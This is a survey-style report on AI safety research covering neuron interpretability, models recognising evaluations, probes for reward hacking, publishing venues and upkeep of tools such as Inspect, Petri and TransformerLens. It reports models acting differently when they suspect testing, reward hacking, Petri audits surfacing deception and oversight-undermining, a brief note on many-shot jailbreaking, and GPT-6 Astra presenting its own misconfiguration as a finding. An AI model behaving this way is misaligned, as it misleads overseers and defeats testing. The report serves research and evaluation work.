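Researchers had turned to SAEs because of an earlier negative finding that a single neuron, the basic unit of a network, can respond to unrelated concepts. In a well-known example, one neuron in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neuron. If so, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study the network, and SAEs were supposed to do that.

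In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata had helped to discover the cat-and-car neuron and now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. He thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to cats' faces and cars, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that it also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes. A neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and Cammarata counts each as a "neuron pole". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a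 single thing.

In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of neurons. The essay's critics and admirers both quoted the two figures together, but thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that they are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. The 1.7% was for GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons, and Cammarata now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. The model has not changed since 2023, but the tools for describing neurons have improved, and the standard for a good description may have become looser, which is one of Nanda's objections. Nanda said the essay was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

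At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) took a different approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looking at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, text about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's claim, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times.

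Two other papers strengthen the case for neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that tracing a model's computation takes no more neurons than SAE features, so the extra network may be unnecessary for this purpose. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, turned off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model, which increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. Another model, given written descriptions of the neurons, could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, although the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task easier. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

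So the negative conclusion about neurons that guided the field for years may have been partly due to the limits of the tools of the time, and the same could be true of the conclusion about SAEs. But most of the new evidence is about whether people can read neurons, and readable features were not enough to make SAEs useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour.

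This is close to what Google DeepMind found with SAEs. The narrow 2025 result, that a trained classifier is usually best when labelled examples exist, has therefore held up with a different method and different models. People's broader conclusions about what can be understood inside a network have changed much more.

Nanda also has a more basic worry that people may understand much of what neurons do and still miss what matters. According to Hindustan Times, he gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it is active at the same time as a neuron for socks. Being able to read a high percentage of neurons would not rule this out.

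### When a model expects to be tested

What the model thought was going on did not matter in the experiments on harmful intent, because people had written and labelled the prompts, but it matters a great deal when researchers test how a model behaves. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

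The 96% figure measures how often the model considered the possibility that it was being tested, not how often this changed what it did. Anthropic has a closer measure, which uses interpretability tools to judge whether a model's internal belief that it is being tested shaped a real choice. It did in 43% of the transcripts from the automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that even this measure does not show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. A model could notice every test and still behave the same way in real use, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Readers need a measurement of the effect to know how far to adjust the other results.

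The effect does not always make the model look better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the same models' behavior in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

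The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. When a model correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, 61.3% of attempts succeeded. When it guessed that it should resist malicious instructions hidden in its input, only 22.8% did. The study covered only six models, and the researchers could match tests to real cases only approximately. Still, it shows that nobody can correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that models are always a little worse than they look.

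Models' ability to recognise tests also makes it harder to test methods. Suppose researchers train a probe to detect deception using staged scenarios that the model recognises as the deceptive examples and ordinary conversations as the honest ones. The probe could learn to detect the model's belief that it is being tested. It would then do very well on more staged scenarios but might miss real deception completely. This is the same kind of fault as the question marks in Google DeepMind's data, but it is harder to find because the difference is inside the model rather than in the text. Researchers can reduce the risk by using staged scenarios for the honest examples too.

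### Evidence that results carry over

The most direct way to find out whether tests on present models predict anything about later ones would be to make the prediction in advance. Researchers could publish several methods, the task and the ranking they expect, then run everything unchanged on the next generation of models. Five methods can be ranked in 120 different orders, so a correct prediction would be hard to explain by luck. Researchers would need to repeat this over several generations, because a method can work for a while and then fail.

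Linear probes have something like this record, though nobody planned it. They did well on Gemma 2 9B in March 2025. Kramár and colleagues then made probes work on the much more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only after replacing a design that failed on long prompts. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reports that probes can detect reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a higher score, while it is happening. According to Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Anthropic already uses probes as guardrails. The general approach has kept working on newer models for about a year and a half, though particular designs have not always done so. Much of this evidence comes from companies that build or sell the probes, and a company's use of a safeguard does not show how much the safeguard misses.

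Booth also reports on a newer technique that Goodfire has tested only on models about 1/300th the size of the most advanced ones. It uses probes during training to reward a model for solving a task in the right way. Goodfire expects it to work better on larger models because they represent concepts more cleanly. Cammarata similarly claims that larger networks have more specialised neurons. If they are right, tests on small models underestimate how well interpretability methods work on larger ones. Anyone with access to a range of model sizes could check this now.

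For tests of behaviour, researchers would also need to repeat comparisons with real use, like Hsu and Arnesen's, for each new model. OpenAI warns that a scenario that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next, and that models can detect even a simulation based on real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers.

The hardest case is when people can no longer tell good behaviour from bad, so nobody can supply the labels that probes need. Methods that need no labels might then work better. Kantamneni and colleagues came close to testing this when they reduced the number of examples and corrupted the labels, and SAEs did not outperform simple probes. But they corrupted the labels at random, and random errors tend to cancel out, whereas a person fooled by a capable model would keep repeating the same mistake.

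One of their datasets, which labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, did contain human mistakes. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample. A single SAE feature was about as accurate as an ordinary probe over the whole dataset, but considerably more accurate on the sentences with wrong labels. This result covers only one feature on one dataset, and a classifier that copies people's mistakes less closely is bound to look better on those sentences. A larger experiment with systematic errors in the labels, on tasks where researchers know the right answers, would show whether the methods rank differently when human judgement fails.

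## Do conferences, journals and forums reward applied work?

The share of AI safety papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to a 2026 count of all 55,794 papers they had accepted since 2019. The number of safety papers rose from 9 to 999, even though the count appeared before the 2026 NeurIPS took place.

Some topics did much better than others. The table gives a selection from the 2,328 safety papers of all years.

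| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training (teaching models to behave as intended) | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness (withstanding inputs designed to cause errors) | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 12% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% |
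| Control (limiting the harm that a misaligned model could do) | 9 | 0.4% |

Researchers working on the four largest topics mostly run experiments, while agent foundations is almost pure theory. The conferences therefore publish far more experimental safety work than theory, but this doesn't mean they reward practical results.

### What the count leaves out

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper.

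The boundaries between these classes are fuzzy, since a method that stops a model from making things up could belong to either of the first two. But random mistakes cannot explain the rise. Even if all 9 of the 2019 labels were mistakes, the model would have mislabelled only 0.33% of that year's papers, and the same error rate would produce about 40 papers wrongly labelled as safety in 2026. A change in how authors describe their work is harder to rule out. As safety became a popular subject, some authors probably began to mention it in abstracts that would once have been about reliability.

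It is also hard to tell from a paper's topic what kind of work it contains. An interpretability paper can contain a theorem, a piece of software or a test on a practical task, and the count doesn't distinguish between them. The count also leaves out rejected papers, so it can't show what reviewers prefer. If a hypothetical conference accepted 600 of 3,000 applied papers and 30 of 100 theoretical ones, it would publish twenty times as many applied papers even though it accepted only 20% of them, compared with 30% of the theoretical ones.

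Much of the field's work appears elsewhere, in workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts. The count also does not cover AAAI, another large AI conference, which had a separate timetable for alignment papers at its 2026 meeting. The low figure for dangerous-capability evaluations is probably due as much to where people publish them as to how conference reviewers judge them, because AI companies usually report such tests in system cards. Anthropic researchers appear on only 51 of the conference papers from all eight years.

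Most of the growth has come from people outside the established safety organisations. Known safety organisations or funders supported 5 of the 9 papers in 2019, and 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available in 2026. These figures are minimums, because the search covered a fixed list of organisations and only parts of each paper, but the fall from over half to about a sixth is large.

### What NeurIPS asks of applied papers

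NeurIPS (2026) introduced "contribution types" for its main track in April. Authors now label a paper as general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, or negative results, and reviewers apply the usual criteria differently to each. For example, reviewers may not penalise a theory paper for having no experiments.

The use-inspired type seems well suited to applied work. One of the example papers estimates the height of forest canopies. Its core models were not new, but its training objective was designed to suit the particular features of the data. However, NeurIPS tells reviewers that the need must already exist among users outside the NeurIPS community. A company that wants a cheap way to detect requests for help with cyberattacks has a real need, but its engineers may well attend NeurIPS. A strict reviewer could therefore decide that a paper on such a detector belongs under another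 type.

Researchers could submit an applied paper to NeurIPS as a general paper. Reviewers ask whether the work handles a difficult task better than earlier work did, but they are also told to value new insights from evaluating existing methods as highly as new methods. The written guidelines are therefore more open to applied results than NeurIPS's reputation for rewarding novelty and higher benchmark scores suggests. However, reviewers may not follow them closely, and the new paper types are too recent to have a track record.

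The standard for negative results is deliberately high. The finding must contradict something many people believe, and the authors must analyse why it holds. Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison of sparse autoencoders with simple probes might well qualify, because many researchers had expected the autoencoders to perform better. A report that a known method failed on one more model would not qualify.

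NeurIPS has a separate track for evaluations and datasets, which covers benchmarks and some tools. It asks reviewers to check that a tool is robust and "not just a demo", that outsiders can install and extend it, and that it fills a real gap. A tool submitted without its code will normally be rejected. A paper introducing a benchmark does not have to show that any method beats a baseline, and the track is also open to work that reproduces or stress-tests existing evaluations.

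Software such as Inspect would suit this track well, but a tool for steering a model or removing dangerous knowledge from it would have to help with evaluation too. Even an evaluation tool must go meaningfully beyond existing ones, which is a problem for someone who has spent a year making an existing tool more reliable. Reviewing for the 2026 track began on 29 May, and authors learned the decisions on 24 September, nearly four months later.

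### A journal for claims that outlast the model

The newest venue, the Alignment Journal, has the opposite emphasis. Its founders think alignment research lacks a suitable place to publish. In their view, traditional journals are slow and their reviewers often don't know the field. Machine-learning conferences put too much weight on short-term capabilities, and their reviewers are rushed and have little incentive to review carefully. Workshops filter papers poorly and don't give authors a publication that counts towards a career. On forums, a few popular posts get deep scrutiny, but most others get hardly any from experts.

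They chose a journal over a new conference mainly because authors can submit to a journal at any time and its editors can look for reviewers in neighbouring disciplines, whereas a conference usually draws reviewers from its participants. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) gave a similar reason in October for dropping its yearly deadline, saying that editors who assign all the reviewers at once end up choosing people who are available but may not be experts on the paper.

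The Alignment Journal seeks papers whose main claim would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark were deleted. Theorems and formal frameworks qualify, as do conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". Experiments are welcome if they test such a claim.

We can apply this test to work described in earlier sections by imagining that every copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash disappeared. Kramár and colleagues found on that model that their probes roughly matched classifiers that need much more compute, and this finding would lose most of its interest. Their explanation of why averaging fails on long prompts would still be interesting, because the arithmetic is the same for any model. So would Wu and colleagues' theorems about random networks, which don't depend on a particular model.

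A paper that passes must also meet three criteria. It has to be correct and state any serious caveats as prominently as they deserve, in the abstract if necessary. It has to offer insight into intelligent systems, which a better benchmark score usually does not. It should also be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read at the moment. For papers that might only be useful to someone someday, the editors suggest arXiv or a venue that judges only correctness.

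Editors reject several common kinds of applied paper without sending them to reviewers:

- benchmark and dataset papers
- evaluations of what a model can do, or tends to do, without a theoretical or conceptual advance
- reports of what researchers found inside a model, without a formal claim about what such findings can establish
- training techniques with no principle behind them that authors judge mainly by performance
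- attacks and defences that do not engage with theory

The journal's reasoning is sensible up to a point. Companies replace their models within months, so a result about one model dates quickly, and conferences already take many such papers. But developers and governments have to make decisions about particular models, and the results the journal turns away can be the most important ones for those decisions. General questions also often begin as observations about one system. For example, researchers learned a good deal about evaluation awareness by testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before anybody had a theory of it. The editors do especially welcome rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in the most advanced systems. They also want more negative results, including refutations of published work and attempts at formalisation that failed for a clear reason, although the founders did not at first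 plan to take replications of experiments.

### Paying reviewers and publishing what they think

The journal pays its reviewers. The Alignment Journal's founders proposed a scale in April 2026, which they expected to adjust. In dollars, a reviewer would earn

payment = q × (100 + 20p) + 100w + 300s

Here p is the number of pages without appendices, and q is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for an ordinary one. The number of weeks left before the four-week deadline when the review is submitted is w, and each is worth $100. The reviewer who writes the published summary has an s of 1, and the others have 0. A reviewer who wrote an excellent review of a 20-page paper two weeks early, along with the summary, would earn 2 × 500 + 200 + 300 = $1,500. The founders think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable, compared with the $50,000–200,000 they estimate a typical American research paper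 costs to produce.

Paying reviewers may cause problems. Reviewers could argue with editors over whose review was excellent, and editors could favour their friends. Most reviewers at government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute cannot accept payment, though they can have it donated to charity, so the incentive is weaker for some of the people who know most about testing models.

Every accepted paper appears with a summary by one of its reviewers, which the founders first called a reviewer abstract. It describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers, and the reviewer can draw on the whole confidential discussion to write it. Authors who cannot agree to the wording may withdraw their paper. The founders tried this out on the proceedings of a 2025 conference, at a total cost of about $850 per paper, and had less conflict with authors than they expected. In one summary,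 the philosopher Daniel Alexander Herrmann explained why a paper on decision theory was worth reading, but warned that its theorems relied on strong assumptions and that people hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic.

Applied papers need this kind of summary at least as much. Someone choosing a safety monitor would want an independent expert to tell them which models its developers tested it on and how good their baselines were. For now, most such papers are outside the journal's scope.

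Submissions opened on schedule. The editors first invited selected authors, and on 22 October 2026 MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the journal was open. Its website then listed four papers under review. One gives conditions under which a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions even though each reviewer may be misaligned. Another is about when training on an imperfect stand-in for human values would lead to catastrophe. A third extends a theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain a model of their world, and the fourth reviews the limitations of methods for controlling superintelligence. None of the four presents a tool or has a practical test as its main result, though four early papers are a tiny sample.

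### What each channel favours

Forums and social media have no reviewers to satisfy, so authors compete for readers' attention instead. In a 2018 statement, which Pablo (2022) quotes in a wiki entry, the founders of the AI Alignment Forum said that two decades earlier they might have invested in a journal or conference, but that an online forum could offer much faster and more comprehensive peer review.

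Public discussion sometimes provides the scrutiny expected of peer review. Marks and Nanda's public exchange about what the sparse autoencoder results meant was more searching than many referees' reports. But nobody has to review a forum post, and a dull one may get no comments. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that researchers have less reason to publish at a conference if their influence depends on "how many Twitter likes you get".

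| Channel | What it favours | Applied work that does well | Applied work that tends to miss out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference main track | New insight, often with better results than earlier methods | A method that clearly beats good baselines | Small gains and unsurprising failures |
| NeurIPS evaluations and datasets track | New and well-documented ways to test AI | Benchmarks and evaluation software | Tools for other purposes, and upkeep of existing ones |
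| Alignment Journal | Conceptual advance that does not depend on one model | Experiments that test a general claim | Benchmarks, and methods judged by performance |
| Workshop | Promising work in progress | First results from a new tool | Work that its authors need for a formal record |
| Forum or social media | Speed and attention | Surprising behaviour in a new model | Useful results that few people find exciting |

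### Useful work that nobody writes up

Some applied work fits none of these channels well. Suppose an engineer finds that a monitoring tool runs a third faster after a small change, or that it misses harmful requests inside spreadsheets. A main-track reviewer would consider neither finding original enough. The evaluations track is for tools that go beyond existing ones, and the Alignment Journal would reject the paper without review. The engineer could post a note on a forum, but most readers don't use the tool, so they would have no reason to vote for the post. The engineer would most likely just change the code and add a one-line description.

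Reports on using existing tools have the same difficulty. A team that has run somebody else's monitor for six months knows how often it raised false alarms, how much staff time those took and what the team eventually switched off. This information would help another organisation decide whether to adopt the monitor more than the original paper would. But the team has no new method and perhaps no controlled comparison, so reviewers have little to credit.

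Small findings can still be worth writing up. Suppose ten teams would each lose two days to the same fault. If one team spent half a day writing a note about it, the other nine could save a total of 18 days. Such notes are scarce because the author loses half a day and other people get almost all of the benefit. A venue that judged only whether a report was correct would remove one obstacle. The Reinforcement Learning Journal comes fairly close, since its reviewers concentrate on technical correctness, but it covers only one branch of machine learning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also argued for putting less weight on novelty, which would help if reviewers agreed.

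### The dispute over formal publication

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, complained on LessWrong in 2023 that AI safety researchers outside universities were not writing up their work properly. According to Transformer, they gave Krueger three reasons: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. Krueger thought they were overlooking people with valuable expertise whom they had never met, and suspected that not publishing also protected them from competition, because anyone who wanted to work on the same problem had to come to them first. Krueger proposed that funders make grants depend on work that outsiders could read and judge.

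The replies were divided. One researcher, who works on neuroscience and alignment, said getting results into conferences could cut the time some people spend on research by half or more, and could change which problems they chose. The researcher had reached many neuroscientists without peer-reviewed papers, by writing clear blog posts and contacting people directly, and thought academics already had too much incentive to put prestige before progress. Another commenter pointed out that thousands of people already depended on funders who wanted publications, and asked what a dozen more would add.

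A defender of peer review argued that researchers decide whether to publish by what they themselves gain and lose, although most of the benefit goes to others. But researchers who care mainly about preventing a catastrophe may already count the benefits to others and still think other work is a better use of their time. The defender also argued that people can easily believe they are making progress when any competent reviewer would tell them that somebody had already done the work.

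There is some evidence that insularity leads to repeated work. Transformer reports complaints from researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle language, that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the main academic venues and "reinvent" existing methods. It also describes a 2025 paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. The paper warns that a small, close-knit group of researchers who already expected scheming might read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Both criticisms are informed, but neither measures how much work people have duplicated or how many claims were wrong.

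Peer review also gives findings legitimacy. Most American adults trust scientists to act in the public interest, and that trust rests partly on such procedures. A safety organisation will have a harder time getting a government to act on its findings if only people close to it have checked them.

However, peer review in its current form has problems. Reviewers work unpaid on dense technical papers, and some hand the job to ChatGPT. ICML condemned this, but also forbade authors from responding by hiding instructions to the chatbot in their papers. The NeurIPS evaluations track bans reviewers from using language models, while the Alignment Journal plans to let authors and reviewers use them freely. The journal also plans to give reviewers a report from a specialised AI service after they have written their own. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that "We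 can't be standing around writing" is how the delay in publishing looks to someone who expects AGI within two years.

Skipping peer review matters less when readers can check the work themselves. If researchers release a probe with its code and data, others can run it on their own examples and see where it fails. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, built a better baseline and showed that some of the good results for sparse autoencoders had relied on weak ones. Readers cannot check a claim about how a closed company model behaved in a private test, so an independent reviewer with access to the evidence would add much more. The case for formal review is therefore weaker for most open tools than for the behavioural findings that attract the most attention.

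Several people in the 2023 discussion favoured arXiv as a compromise, since academics can easily find and cite a preprint. This still takes work, as moderators had rejected some barely changed forum posts, and one researcher who got two accepted had substantially rewritten and expanded both. The Alignment Journal builds on this compromise by requiring every submission to be available as a preprint first. Authors still have to write the paper, but they can share a result immediately and have it reviewed later, which removes most of the conflict between speed and scrutiny.

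### What fellowships and grants ask for

The published criteria of two large programmes cover more than papers, which matters because researchers would have good reason to neglect tools if funders and employers counted only papers. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, which pays outside researchers from September 2026 to February 2027, expects each fellow to produce substantial research, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). Benchmarks and datasets are both tools in this report's sense. OpenAI prefers work with a strong empirical basis, and it selects fellows for research ability, technical judgement and the capacity to get things done, without requiring academic credentials.

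Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder in the field. In the conference count, 120 safety papers acknowledged its support, compared with 10 for the next philanthropic funder. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, for technical safety work or the infrastructure around it. A team that wanted to build testing software full-time could apply without planning to publish.

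Written criteria don't fully predict who gets chosen. A committee comparing two unfamiliar applicants can look up one's papers in a minute but may need hours to judge the other's code, and credit for software is still uneven. In the 2023 discussion, early-career researchers were told that it is hard to be taken seriously without a record that strangers can read. Theorists, meanwhile, have new employers. Astral Codex Ten also reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is founding an institute that aims to hire 10–30 mathematicians for AI safety by January.

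OpenAI's fellowship and Project Tailwind both reward people for starting something, so neither is an obvious source of money for an engineer who wants to spend three months repairing a tool that other researchers already use.

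## What it takes for a released tool to be useful to others

Researchers write much of the code behind AI safety papers for their own use. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, by Hughes and Perez, describes two ways of working. In "de-risk mode", a researcher copies code freely and skips documentation and tests to find out quickly whether an idea works. Perez, who works at Anthropic, does about 75% of his work this way. Many-shot jailbreaking, which gets past a model's safeguards by filling a long prompt with examples of bad answers, began as about 50 lines of code. In "extended project mode", researchers organise the code, test it and review each other's changes, because one bug could mean repeating weeks of experiments.

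A released tool has to work for people other than its authors and keep working with models that come out after it was written, whereas even well-organised project code only has to work for its authors, on the models they chose, until they finish the paper.

### What users need

Documentation has to cover what newcomers would not think to ask about. In *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs warns users of the auditing tool Petri that a full run takes a few hours and costs a fair amount in fees, and that model providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published its working methods as well as Inspect. A worked example with a known result lets users check that they have installed a tool correctly, and automated tests show its developers when a change breaks something.

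Users also need a licence, because publishing code does not by itself give others permission to copy or change it. Inspect has the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), a package listing from two years after Inspect's release, still labels the software "beta", so users should expect it to change.

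These things mostly need to be done once and then kept up to date. Supporting new models and having someone to fix faults take more work, because AI companies keep releasing models and users keep finding faults.

### Inspect, Petri and TransformerLens

Downloads and stars (bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub) are poor evidence that a tool is useful. An automated system may download the same package every time it runs, and people star projects they never try. Work by outsiders that depended on the tool is better evidence.

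| Tool | What it is for | Who looks after it | Where money has come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Running evaluations of language models | AISI; Arcadia Impact manages a library of evaluations | The British government, with some small donations |
| Petri | Automated audits of a model's behaviour | Meridian Labs, with AISI's red team | Anthropic, at first |
| TransformerLens | Studying a model's internal activity | Jonah Larson, with volunteers | Small grants |

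Inspect Evals, Inspect's library of ready-made evaluations, shows how much upkeep a tool can need. AISI worked on it with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, according to Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals*. Without it, researchers would have to get each benchmark running from its original code, which is often poor. The library had more than 90 evaluations by September 2025, when Arcadia Impact appealed for funding. Arcadia Impact had asked AISI to pay for three full-time posts instead of 1.5, but a tight budget and a new tax requirement had left it with 1.2. That gave it less than two-thirds of the engineering time needed to answer most bug reports and proposed changes within three days.

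Users at AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, had told Arcadia Impact that some evaluations crashed, while others had badly configured tools or let models cheat without anyone noticing. An update to another organisation's software could stop an evaluation from working or, worse, quietly change its results. Users who did not trust the library ran their own checks, duplicating one another's work. Hobbhahn and Nanda helped fund the appeal, but both thought a larger funder should take over.

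The appeal included warm statements from AISI staff, but these are weak evidence because Arcadia Impact had asked for them and AISI was already paying for the work. CAISI provided stronger evidence when it based its own version of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, on the one in Inspect Evals. Other organisations also build on Inspect itself, and UK AISI lists extensions by Transluce, Fulcrum Research and Anthropic (Petri).

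Petri is the open-source version of the automated auditor that Anthropic used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, called a seed. The auditor model invents a user and a background, then talks to the target model for up to 30 turns, going back to try something else if the target resists. A grader model then scores the conversation and cites the messages that support each score. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that 111 seeds brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and other misbehaviour among 14 models. Petri runs on Inspect, so Anthropic used AISI's tool to make this finding.

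AISI has used Petri in return, starting with an early copy in some of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says the institute has since made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research.

A behavioural test can go out of date while its code still runs, because newer models recognise it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote unrealistic seeds and added a checker that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. These changes reduced signs that Claude models recognised the test by a median of 47.3%. But *Petri 2.0* also made the opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and some models seem to have missed them. This probably partly explains why those models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative.

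Anthropic later gave Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation, so that people would see the tool's results as neutral. Neutrality matters here because Petri compares Anthropic's models with its competitors'.

TransformerLens lets researchers read and change a model's internal activity while the model runs. Its developers used to rewrite every type of model to fit one common design, so that a researcher's code for one would work on the others. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls adding new models the biggest difficulty with this approach. Each new architecture (the arrangement of a model's parts) took a lot of work, and a hidden bug in the rewritten model could lead a researcher to findings that were not true of the original. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps the original model and uses an adapter to show the library where each part is. It supports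 48 architectures, compared with about two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out, and its tests check each adapted model's output against the original's.

The new design began with little money and depended on a few people who knew each other. Nanda, who created the library, paid for two months' work on it. The request, posted on the funding site Manifund, was for $10,000 for the maintainer, Bryce Meyer, and $3,000 for Meyer's mentee. Nanda declared a conflict of interest because the work would benefit some of his own projects. Meyer recalls in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he became the part-time maintainer after a chat with another developer. When Meyer needed to step back, Larson, who knew him from an earlier job, took over in February 2026.

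One commenter on the funding request counted more than 500 public code repositories that depended on TransformerLens, including some from Meta, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. Callum McDougall said it had been invaluable for creating ARENA, a training course for people entering AI safety. This is good evidence that the library has saved people work, but the count does not show which findings depended on it, and some of those repositories may contain no findings.

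The link to a finding is clearer for Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's published collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma models. Kantamneni and colleagues relied mainly on it when they compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods. Its release helped them expose the autoencoders' weaknesses, which counts in its favor as a tool. Trained components like these need less upkeep than software, but an autoencoder trained on one model is of little use on a very different one.

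### Who gets the credit

Developers can earn academic credit for their software by publishing a paper about it that users can cite. The citations give them something to show an employer. The Journal of Open Source Software publishes short papers of this kind, and its reviewers examine the code, documentation and tests. The NeurIPS evaluations and datasets track also accepts submissions about evaluation tools.

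People who maintain the software later benefit much less from citations. Meridian Labs asks Petri's users to cite two reports, one from 2025 with eight authors and one from 2026 with three, both from before it took over the project. Someone who joined today and spent a year fixing bugs would gain nothing from those citations.

Grants for maintenance tend to be small and short. Duong, a software engineer, wanted about $15,000 a month to replace an industry salary while improving Inspect. Hobbhahn provided $10,000 a month for two months and called the project an obviously good funding opportunity. Duong worked for seven months, five of them unpaid, and made 56 changes that the maintainers accepted. Meridian Labs based two of its own packages on Duong's work. Duong was still looking for long-term funding and asked for another $10,000 for the next month.

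Maintenance is hard to reward partly because, unlike the release of a new benchmark, its successes are invisible. If someone fixes a fault before it spoils an experiment, nobody sees the wrong result it would have caused. Each organisation that benefits also has a reason to wait for another to pay. A large user can solve this by funding the maintenance itself, as AISI does for Inspect Evals, but then everyone else depends on that user's budget.

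### What changes when AI writes the code

With AI, building a tool takes much less work. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those working with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up from changing only the model. The experiment covered a single task, and success was easy to measure by how long the program took to run, so the gain may be smaller where people have to decide what counts as good.

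Much of a tool's cost comes after its release. If it takes B hours to build and m hours a month to maintain, the total after t months is

B + m × t

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool takes 200 hours to build and 20 hours a month to maintain. Over three years, it takes 200 + 20 × 36 = 920 hours. If AI cuts the building time by 90%, the total is still 740 hours, only about 20% less. If AI also halves the maintenance time, the total falls to 380 hours. Larson is working on reducing maintenance with a tool that would have Claude draft the adapter for each new architecture. TransformerLens already has tests that could catch many mistakes in these drafts.

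Judging results is harder to delegate to models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives models tasks from its own work and grades them by the standard it expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models met 65% of the requirements and did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

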